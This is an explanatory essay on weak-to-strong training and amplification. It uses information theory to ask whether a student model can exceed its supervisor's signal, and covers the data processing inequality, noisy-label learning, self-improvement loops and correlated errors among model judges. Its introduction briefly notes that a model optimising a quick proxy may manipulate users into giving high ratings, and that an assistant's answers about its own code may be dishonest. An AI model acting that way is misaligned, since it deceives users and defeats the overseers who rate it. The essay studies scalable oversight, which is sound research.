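# Can weak-to-strong training and amplification produce outputs more informative than the supervisor's signal?

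## What the two schemes are, and what "more informative" can mean

Weak-to-strong training and amplification are two ways of training an AI model on tasks for which nobody has a reliable supply of right answers. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable person or model labels examples, and a more capable model learns from the labels. In amplification, a person or model produces better answers with help, such as more computation, a search procedure or a team of assistants, and a new model then learns to reproduce those answers. Both are meant to prepare for AI systems working on problems that the people training them cannot judge. How much they can help depends on whether a trained model's output can be better, in some definite sense, than the signal that trained it.

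Developers now steer models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kinds of answer they prefer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) that this works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person cannot reliably check whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant's answers about it are honest.

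Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, had described the same gap five years earlier by asking where a training signal can come from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. Christiano et al. call tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge the result. Long-run outcomes would supply a signal, but only after years. Developers tend to use a quick proxy instead, such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for the proxy may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

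### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of the human supervisor, so they can run the experiment today and check the result. They first train this model, the weak supervisor, on true labels (the correct answers), but it still makes mistakes. It then labels examples it did not train on, so that its labels reflect its ability rather than its memory. Finally, a larger model, the student, trains on those labels without seeing the true ones. The supervisor's signal is everything the supervisor passes on. Here it consists of labels; in other schemes it can be preferences, scores, demonstrations or answers to sub-questions.

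The training objective rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong, so the student may learn only to copy. It could do better than the supervisor by using prior knowledge from its pretraining and architecture. For example, a model that can write complicated code may already represent whether a piece of code follows its instructions. The labels would then only need to identify the task, rather than teach it.

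To measure how much the student gains, the experimenters train one more copy of the large model, this time on true labels, and treat its accuracy as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test items correctly, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the student trained on true labels 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so training on weak labels recovered half of the available gap. The PGR is 1 if the student does as well with weak labels as with true ones, 0 if it only matches its supervisor, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

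The PGR does not show the size of the gap. Accuracies of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, for a gain of only one point. The PGR also does not compare the student with the obvious alternative, which is to train the large model on whatever few true labels are available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds an "outperforming ratio", which is the excess error of the model trained on those few true labels divided by the excess error of the weakly trained student. If the few true labels alone had brought the large model to 80%, and perfect accuracy were attainable, the outperforming ratio in the example would be 20/25, or 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the weak labels were the worse choice, even though the PGR is still 0.5.

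Both measures need true labels, which won't exist for tasks that no person can judge. Experimenters can therefore compute a PGR only on stand-in tasks with known answers. Later work still uses this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same models and formula, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the set-up as a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision.

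### Amplification

Amplification is a loop of two steps. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, writes it as a recursion:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

H is a person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. In the amplifying step, H works on a problem with several copies of A[n] as assistants. This combination is slow, but it should answer better than one copy of A[n] alone. In the distilling step, a new model, A[n+1], is trained to give the combination's answers on its own. Copies of A[n+1] are the assistants in the next round.

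Amplification can start with a model that answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues do. In the first round the person is in effect working alone, and the model learns the simple answers a person can give unaided. The person can then, with the model's help, take on questions that break down into those simple ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that people must be able to divide a piece of the task into clear smaller parts and do the smallest parts themselves. For example, someone who could never secure a whole computer network might still be able to split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction of the two, and to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

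The loop can work without a person. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used search as its amplifier. It looked ahead from a position to find better moves than its neural network would choose without search, then trained the network on those moves. Christiano and colleagues point out that the rules of Go settle who has won, whereas nothing outside the process defines a good answer in their scheme. The standard comes from how the person divides questions and combines the replies. The supervisor's signal therefore consists of small judgments, and the finished model may answer large questions that the person never answered.

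### Measuring a signal in bits

Accuracy is one way to compare an output with a signal. Information theory supplies another, and the two can disagree. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, while a two-headed coin has zero. As *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains, a fact that rules out half of the probability provides exactly one bit of information.

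Now suppose that someone looks at the coin and reports it over a bad telephone line, the situation that Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, uses to derive the next quantity. The mutual information between coin X and report Y is the uncertainty before the report minus the average uncertainty that remains after it:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Claude Shannon worked through an example in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A source sends 1,000 fair binary digits a second, and noise flips one in a hundred. The listener receives 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because not knowing which digits are wrong reduces the information by 0.081 bits per digit. If the line delivers pure noise, half the digits are still right, but it transmits no information, since the listener would do as well by flipping a coin.

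The same calculation gives the following values for one report of a fair coin, when errors are equally likely for heads and tails.

| Reports that are right | Bits per report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.919 |
| 100% | 1 |

A report that is right 75% of the time carries more than six times as much information as one that is right 60% of the time. A report that is always wrong carries a full bit, because a listener who knows this can reverse it. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a yes-or-no label conveys at most one bit, however much the labeller knows.

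### Four meanings of "more informative"

The weakest claim is that the student is more accurate than the supervisor, judged item by item. PGR measures this improvement, which *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) calls "pseudolabel correction". A pseudolabel is a label from an unreliable source.

A much stronger claim is that the student's outputs have more mutual information with the truth than the whole signal has, meaning all the labels taken together. A student can be more accurate than its supervisor without meeting this standard. Suppose three questions are rewordings of one another, so they have the same true answer, which is yes or no with equal chance. The supervisor is right 60% of the time on each, and its errors are independent. A student that gives the majority answer to all three is right when at least two of the labels are, which happens 64.8% of the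 time. It is therefore more accurate than the supervisor on every question. But the majority answer carries only 0.064 bits about the truth, while the three labels together carry 0.084, because they also show whether the vote was unanimous. Shannon noted that a sender can make errors rare by repeating a message many times. The receiver still learns no more than the repeated messages contain.

The result changes if the questions are unrelated. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the labels are right 60% of the time, again with independent errors. Together, the labels carry about 29 bits about the answers. Each label is evidence only about its own question, so a student with no other information can do no better than repeat the labels, at 60% accuracy. If a student reached 75%, its outputs would carry at least 189 bits about the answers, and the other 160 would have to come from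 another source, such as prior knowledge or an outside check. The same rise in accuracy can therefore come from pooling the labels or from a second source of information, and a PGR alone does not distinguish the two.

Another claim is about usability. Shannon's measure takes no account of the work a reader must do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are of no use to anyone who cannot break it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a computationally bounded observer, one that can run only a limited set V of prediction methods:

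I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Each term on the right is the lowest average surprise at the true value of Y that any method in V can achieve, one without X and the other with X. If V includes every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

In a simple example, the supervisor sends two random binary digits, and the true answer is "yes" exactly when they match. Together the digits carry one bit of Shannon information about the answer. A reader who can use only one digit gets zero usable bits, because one digit alone doesn't change the odds of a match. If a student compares the digits and outputs "yes" or "no", the usable information for that reader rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

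Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot raise its mutual information with an outside variable. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The theorem still holds for Shannon mutual information, but the corresponding rule for I_V fails.

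Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea beyond any particular question a reader wants answered. Shannon had remarked that a machine computing the digits of π has zero entropy, because its output is fully determined. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned almost nothing, because the rules of its games and its training procedure are both short to write down. Finzi and colleagues find that conclusion absurd for a program that plays better than any human. Their alternative, epiplexity, measures the structure that a bounded observer can extract from data and excludes whatever still looks random to that observer. It does not measure whether that structure is useful for a given task, so a high value does not guarantee that a student will answer any particular question correctly.

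The remaining claim is that the student is right on items the supervisor cannot judge. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls this "coverage expansion" when those items have no labels, and Burns and colleagues call it "easy-to-hard generalization" when the supervisor labels the easy items reliably and leaves the hard ones blank. Overall accuracy can hide whether it has happened. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the 500 test items it can judge and guesses on the other 500, which gives it the 60% accuracy of the earlier example. One student gets every judgeable item right and guesses on the rest. Another gets 75% right in each half. Both score 75% overall, and against a 90% ceiling both have a PGR of 0.5, but only the second has learned anything about the items the supervisor cannot judge. To tell the two students apart, an experimenter needs true labels for the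 hard half, which people supervising a more capable model would not have.

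## The limit that information theory sets

No student's outputs can carry more information about the truth than all of its inputs carry together, however the experimenter chooses the test items. The data processing inequality is the exact form of this limit, and its proof takes only a few lines.

### The inequality and its proof

Let T be the truth, S the supervisor's signal and Y the student's output. Suppose for now that the student works from S alone. The truth can then affect Y only through S, so a reader who already has S learns nothing more about T from Y. In symbols, I(T;Y|S) = 0, where I(T;Y|S) is the average number of bits by which Y reduces uncertainty about T for someone who already knows S.

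The proof adds up the information in S and Y in both possible orders:

I(T;S,Y) = I(T;S) + I(T;Y|S) = I(T;Y) + I(T;S|Y).

Since I(T;Y|S) is zero, and mutual information is never negative,

I(T;Y) = I(T;S) − I(T;S|Y) ≤ I(T;S).

The subtracted term, I(T;S|Y), is the information the student discarded. In the earlier example of three reworded questions, this was the 0.02 bits that recorded whether the vote was unanimous.

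Randomness in training does not raise the limit. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, point out that chance affects a network's starting weights, the order of the examples and the sampling of answers, all of which can change what the student learns. But if the random numbers have no connection with the truth, S and the random numbers together carry exactly as much information about T as S does alone.

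### Adding prior knowledge and feedback

A real student has more to work with than the signal. Let P be its prior knowledge and E any feedback from outside, such as the result of an experiment or the verdict of a proof checker. The student computes Y from S, P, E and random numbers that are independent of everything else. The inequality now applies to all the inputs as a bundle:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;S,P,E) = I(T;S) + I(T;P,E|S).

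This formula divides the information about T by source. The supervisor contributes I(T;S), and I(T;P,E|S) is what prior knowledge and feedback add once the signal is known. The output can therefore be more informative than the signal, but by at most I(T;P,E|S). Li and colleagues derive the same formula for models that train on machine-generated data, with the original data in place of the signal and one "external signal" in place of P and E.

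E has to include the question as well as the reply. Suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely combinations and the student tries one at random. The reply "wrong" is useless to someone who doesn't know which combination the student tried. Someone who does know can rule out that combination. On average, a single try supplies about 0.011 bits. If E included only the replies, a student who eventually opened the safe would seem to have gained information from nowhere.

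### A thousand weak labels and two candidates

An extreme case shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose that 1,000 items each have a true label, yes or no, and that all 2^1,000 possible labellings are equally likely at first, so the true labelling has an entropy of 1,000 bits. The student's prior knowledge rules out all but two candidates, one labelling and its exact opposite, with no reason to prefer either. That knowledge provides 999 bits, but by itself it doesn't help the student answer questions. A student that picks a candidate at random gets everything right or everything wrong, so its expected accuracy is 50%.

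The supervisor labels each item with 60% accuracy, and its errors are independent, so the whole signal again carries about 29 bits.

The student counts how many labels agree with each candidate. The correct candidate should agree with about 600 of them and its opposite with about 400. The standard deviation of this count is √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5. The student would choose the wrong candidate only if the correct one's count fell below 500, more than six standard deviations under the expected 600, which happens about once in ten billion times. The student therefore almost certainly chooses the right labelling and scores 100%, for a PGR of 1, although roughly 400 of the labels it learned from were wrong.

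| What the student uses | Bits about the truth | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 29 | 60% |
| Prior knowledge alone | 999 | 50% |
| Both | almost 1,000 | almost 100% |

The information from the two sources adds up to 1,028 bits, more than there are to know, because the sources overlap. For someone who already has the labels, the prior knowledge adds 971 bits, the figure used in the formula. For someone who already has the prior knowledge, the labels add just one bit, the choice between the two candidates. The other 28 bits in the signal repeat what the student already knew. Because the student needs only that one bit, even such a poor supervisor is good enough, and most of its labels are unnecessary. With 100 labels, the student would make the right choice about 98% of the time.

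The student's success depends on that one bit, however. If the supervisor were right only 40% of the time, its labels would carry the same 29 bits, since a reader who knew about the bias could reverse them. But a student that chose the candidate agreeing with more of the labels would pick the wrong one and score zero, below the supervisor's 40%. Faulty prior knowledge also limits the student. If the better of the two candidates were right on only 80% of the items, the labels would agree with it about 56% of the time. The student would almost always choose it, but its accuracy would stay at 80% however many more such labels it received.

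Without the prior knowledge, the student can do no better than repeat the labels, as in the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated questions. The inequality proves this. On unrelated items, outputs with accuracy *a* must carry at least 1,000 × (1 − H(*a*)) bits, where H(*a*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. The student has 29 bits, so its accuracy can be at most 60%. Reaching 90% would take another 502 bits, and reaching 100% another 971. Getting those 971 bits from a yes-or-no checker would take at least about 971 replies, whereas a student that knew the two candidates would need only one.

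The size of the surplus also depends on whether the calculation starts before or after pretraining. The 999 bits count as prior knowledge because the calculation began with every labelling equally likely, as if before pretraining. After pretraining, only two labellings remain possible, so the truth has an entropy of one bit. The labels carry almost all of that bit and the output carries no more than they do, so the surplus disappears. The student scores 100% either way. A claim that outputs contain more information than the signal therefore means little without a statement of what was treated as unknown at the start.

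### Information in a single object

Shannon's quantities are averages over a probability distribution, so a finished proof or a particular set of network weights has no entropy of its own. For an individual object x, mathematicians use Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

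Two objects share information to the extent that describing them together is cheaper than describing them apart:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found that processing cannot increase this quantity either, except by small amounts. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (published in *Information and Control* in 1984), Levin (2026) compares trying to increase it to torturing an uninformed witness. Levin had stated such results without proofs in 1974. Some proofs followed, but Vereshchagin (2019) reports in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* that none had been published for random processing of infinite sequences, and supplies one.

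*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that a fixed program can raise the information in x about y by no more than the program's length, up to a small constant. A program can thus seem to produce answers from nothing if someone has written the answers into it. A student's prior knowledge therefore includes its architecture and learning algorithm, along with whatever it absorbed from pretraining data.

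The limit also allows for luck. A random procedure can gain d bits, but only with probability on the order of 2^−d. A person guessing a 20-bit password will be right about once in a million tries, and will then have 20 bits that nobody supplied. Shannon's inequality also permits this, but because it concerns averages, it doesn't show how rare such a gain is in a single case.

### Can a closed system improve itself?

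These results are the basis of a common argument against self-improving AI. Suppose a model generates its own training data, a new model learns from the data, and the cycle repeats with no input from outside. Call the model after t rounds M[t]. Each model depends on the truth only through the one before it, so

I(T;M[t+1]) ≤ I(T;M[t]).

Li and colleagues call such a loop "information-closed". The last model has no more information about the truth than the first, however many rounds the loop runs. If the first model's training didn't determine the outcome of a certain chemical reaction, the loop can produce the right answer only by a lucky guess, and the system would have no way to verify it.

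The models can still get better at their task. The majority vote over three labels lost information and still raised accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. Accuracy can also rise when a model trains on its own most frequent answers. In one run in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it rose until the fourth round and then declined. The inequality does not predict this decline, because it allows a loop to preserve all the information it began with. Li and colleagues have to bring in finite samples, limited capacity and approximation errors to explain why information would be lost.

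An outside check changes the bound. If E is the feedback in a given round, then

I(T;M[t+1]) ≤ I(T;M[t]) + I(T;E|M[t]).

Random sampling gives the student a variety of answers to try, and the check shows which ones to keep. Li and colleagues count compilers, proof checkers and experimental environments as external signals, along with "frozen" judges, which are models that stay fixed while the student changes. A frozen copy of the original student can restore something that a later version has forgotten, but to take the system past what the original knew, a judge must have learned from something else.

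Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, models self-improvement as rounds of training in which a share α of the data comes from outside and the rest from the current model. If α is zero and training is perfect, each round just reproduces the old model, because that model best fits its own outputs. Finite samples also introduce errors, and Zenil argues that the system must degenerate as α approaches zero. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, usually assume less and less human or environmental input, which Zenil takes to mean that α approaches zero.

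The weak step in Zenil's argument is the one from autonomy to a vanishing α. Zenil defines outside data to include feedback from an environment, the results of simulations and outputs that an external verifier has approved, none of which requires a person. A system that ran its own experiments could therefore have a steady supply of outside data without human help. On the example of AlphaZero, Zenil replies that its success depends on a perfect verifier, and that no such verifier exists for open-ended language or reasoning. But the inequality does not require a perfect verifier. Labels that were right only 60% of the time were enough in the example above, and an unreliable verifier also adds information as long as its verdicts are connected with the truth in some way that the student has not already captured. The kind of error matters more. Li and colleagues note that independent errors tend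 to cancel over many examples, whereas a consistent bias builds up.

Zenil published the paper in January 2026 and has since revised it with co-authors. An earlier version claimed that learning by searching for the shortest program that reproduces the data could "escape" the inequality. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, such a search finds a program that prints the even numbers, and so predicts 10 and 12, which were not in the data. This is a good way to learn, but it doesn't escape the inequality, because the preference for short programs comes from the learner and so belongs under P or in the probabilities at the start of the account. The preference also helps only when the true rule is short, as Zenil states.

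In the revision, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim accept that the inequality still holds with such preferences. They now argue that it sets a ceiling but doesn't determine which method to use. That seems right, and the 1,000-item example supports it. A student that copies the labels and one that compares them with its two candidates have the same inputs and the same ceiling, but the first scores 60% and the second 100%.

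### Information that is present but hard to extract

Even a student with a good method may need far more computation than it has, and mutual information does not measure this. The number 8,633 is the product of only one pair of primes, 89 and 97, so in Shannon's sense, stating the factors adds zero bits to the product. The same is true of the product of two 500-digit primes, which no published method could factor in a reasonable time on existing computers. A student that learned to factor such numbers would be extremely useful, even though its answers would add no information by this measure.

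Kolmogorov complexity also ignores computation, since it counts the length of a program but not how long it runs. Levin acknowledges that the theory generally leaves speed aside, and offers another measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. Consider a 40-bit key and a scrambled fingerprint that only this key matches. Given the fingerprint, the key has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can try every key until one fits. But the program may need about 2^40 attempts, which adds roughly 40 bits under Levin's measure, about as many as it takes to write out the key. Unless someone finds a shortcut, having the fingerprint doesn't make the key less complex by that measure. Xu and colleagues and Finzi and colleagues also try to account for computation, by proposing measures of information for observers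 with limited computing power.

For language models, the distinction explains how self-training might help without violating the theorem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information it lacks. They suggest that it may have "hidden knowledge" that is hard to reach, and that self-improvement is "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". A model can quickly compute the probability it assigns to any complete answer, but finding the most probable answer is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 words, and Huang and colleagues show that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Training can store the results of a slow search so that the model later produces them immediately. Whether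 a model's most probable answers are also the best ones is an empirical question, as Huang and colleagues recognise, and the answer does not depend on the theorem.

So the inequality restricts self-improvement much less when the inputs already determine the answer, as the rules of Go determine which moves are best. The obstacle is then the amount of computation needed to find the answer. More computation cannot settle a fact that the inputs leave open, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run or a preference a person has never expressed. The student with two opposite candidates is in this position before it receives any labels. With unlimited computation, it would still have a 50% chance of choosing correctly, and a single label from its unreliable supervisor would raise that to 60%.

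## Averaging out the supervisor's random errors

The simplest way for a student to become more accurate than its supervisor is to combine several labels whose errors are independent. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of 11 such judges is right about 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 99.999%.

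The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of independent judges grows, provided each judge is right more than half the time. If each judge is right 70% of the time and two more join a panel that was decided by one vote, they correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147, since the original majority must be wrong and both new judges right. They overturn a correct verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063, so adding them makes the majority more accurate on average. When each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. For example, the majority of three judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

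### One label for each item

A weak supervisor normally labels each item once, so a majority vote can't correct the errors on individual items. A label that is wrong 30% of the time carries only about 0.12 bits about its own item. But if a single rule determines the answers to all the items, every label is also evidence about the rule, and the student can average over the whole set.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a customs official who wants a rule for recognising smugglers by sight. The official searches each traveller once, but some searches give the wrong result because the official misses a hidden stash or finds contraband that someone else planted in an innocent traveller's bag. The official then compares a list of candidate rules and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest search results.

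This works because random errors affect all the candidates in the same way. Let η be the probability that a label is wrong, and *d* the probability that a candidate rule is wrong. The rule disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement rate = *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + (1 − 2η)*d*.

If η is 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, a rule that is wrong on 5% of items disagrees with 32%, and a coin flip disagrees with 50%. The better rule still has fewer disagreements, but the gaps between rules are only 1 − 2η, or 0.4, times as wide as they would be with error-free labels. The precision of an average improves with the square root of the number of observations, so measuring these narrower gaps equally well takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels.

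Angluin and Laird turned this into a guarantee. In the version that Diochnos (2026) proves in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, the official will almost certainly find a good rule if the number of labelled examples, *m*, satisfies

*m* ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

N is the number of candidate rules, one of which must be correct. ε is the maximum acceptable error rate, and δ is the maximum acceptable probability that the learned rule's error rate exceeds ε. If η is unknown, the learner can use any upper bound on it that is below one half.

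Take 1,000 candidate rules, an acceptable error of 5% and a 2% risk of failure.

| Labels that are wrong | Bits per label | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 | 14,400 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 57,600 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 230,000 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 921,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number |

In the second row, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student more than 95%. A student trained on true labels could reach 100%, so the PGR is above 0.83. Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 7,000 bits in every row but the last. When η is near one half, a label carries about 0.72(1 − 2η)² bits, so keeping the total information the same takes roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

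This is consistent with the limit in the previous section, because picking one rule out of 1,000 takes only ten bits and the labels contain far more than that. The formula also overestimates how many labels are needed. Angluin and Laird mention a better bound, derived by Laird in 1987, that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

The list of candidates is a form of prior knowledge, though it can be a weak one. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the requirement in the second row only from 57,600 labels to 92,100. But with 1,000 unrelated questions, every possible set of answers is a candidate, so N is 2^1,000. The formula gives about 3.5 million labels, or 3,500 per question, and the student is again taking a separate vote on each question.

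The student can estimate its supervisor's error rate, η, without access to true labels. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the supervisor's labels and every other rule disagrees with more, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules estimates η. *REALM* (2026) applies a related idea to training language models. It treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and learns how much weight to give each annotator using only the labels and the annotators' identities.

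The best rule can be hard to find even with enough labels. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard, even when the rules only require certain features to be present together. For some families of rules, they found a fast method that avoids the full search.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

A model trained to imitate many people can in effect take a majority vote among them, without anyone tallying their answers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of human games from the chess site Lichess. They excluded games by players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The training data didn't include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model by playing it against the chess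 program Stockfish at several strengths.

The outcome depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six blunders. The model plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and nearly always at temperatures near 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator of a group cannot outscore the group's best member at temperature 1, because its expected score is the average of the members' scores. At low temperature, it instead follows the group's most popular choice.

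At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives a rating closer to 1450 for the 1000-cap model. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. That pattern is consistent with the vote removing occasional blunders.

The model with a cap of 1500 failed to outplay its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity: a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In positions that came up often, players' moves did become less varied as the cap rose. This evidence is thin because it covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur. Variety is also not enough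 on its own, because the most popular move can still be a bad one.

These ratings were modest even in 2024. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár point to similar networks that reached grandmaster level by learning from positions that Stockfish had evaluated (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). The experiment still provides evidence that a student can improve on its sources by imitation alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and do not take it as a sign of new reasoning.

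A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested the mechanism with independent errors. They simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the text. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, while at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The correct answer can win a vote among the experts with only 20% support because the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives.

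Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions. A model can still outperform every expert if people write mostly about what they know, since the right answer may then be the most common one on each subject.

### Boosting needs true labels

Boosting also combines weak rules into an accurate one, but it uses information that a weak supervisor cannot provide. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) starts with a learning algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing, whatever mix of examples it receives. The algorithm learns a first rule from ordinary examples, a second from a set of examples that the first gets right only half the time, and a third from examples on which the first two disagree. The final answer is the majority vote of the three rules.

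If each rule has an error of at most *a* on its own set of examples, the vote has an error of at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³. For *a* = 0.3, this bound is 21.6%, the same as for three independent judges. Repeatedly combining the resulting rules in the same way lowers the bound to 12%, then 4%, then 0.5%.

Running the algorithm many times and taking a vote could fail, since every run might go wrong on the same items. Schapire's method focuses the training of later rules on the earlier rules' mistakes, but finding those mistakes requires true labels. With weak labels, the method would often pick the wrong items. Suppose the first rule is wrong on 10% of items and the labels are wrong on a random 30%. The rule and the labels would then disagree on 34% of items, made up of 7% where the rule is wrong and 27% where the label is wrong. About four-fifths of the apparent mistakes would therefore be the supervisor's,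 and extra training on them would teach the student to copy those errors.

### Errors that the labels share

More votes help only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

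The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be differences of convention, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and the models were too ready to see contradictions. But panels also fail on questions about law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

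Mixing models from different developers helps a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read true-or-false verdicts from models' internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Selecting whole panels for diversity worked better in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). These panels gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, but by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

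The extreme case is a supervisor that is always wrong about one type of item. Suppose it labels product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and a fifth of the reviews contain a double negative that it always misreads. On the rest it is right 87.5% of the time, with independent errors. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, the same as the judges' at the start of this section, but repeated labels help much less than they did there.

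| Labels per item | Majority right, all errors random | Majority right, double negatives always misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80.0% |

A student that learns a rule from single labels has the same limit. The correct rule agrees with 70% of the labels, but a rule that is right about ordinary reviews and wrong about double negatives agrees with 90%. A student that minimises disagreements will therefore learn the second rule, and more labels will make that outcome more certain. The student will estimate the supervisor's error rate at 10%, when it is actually 30%.

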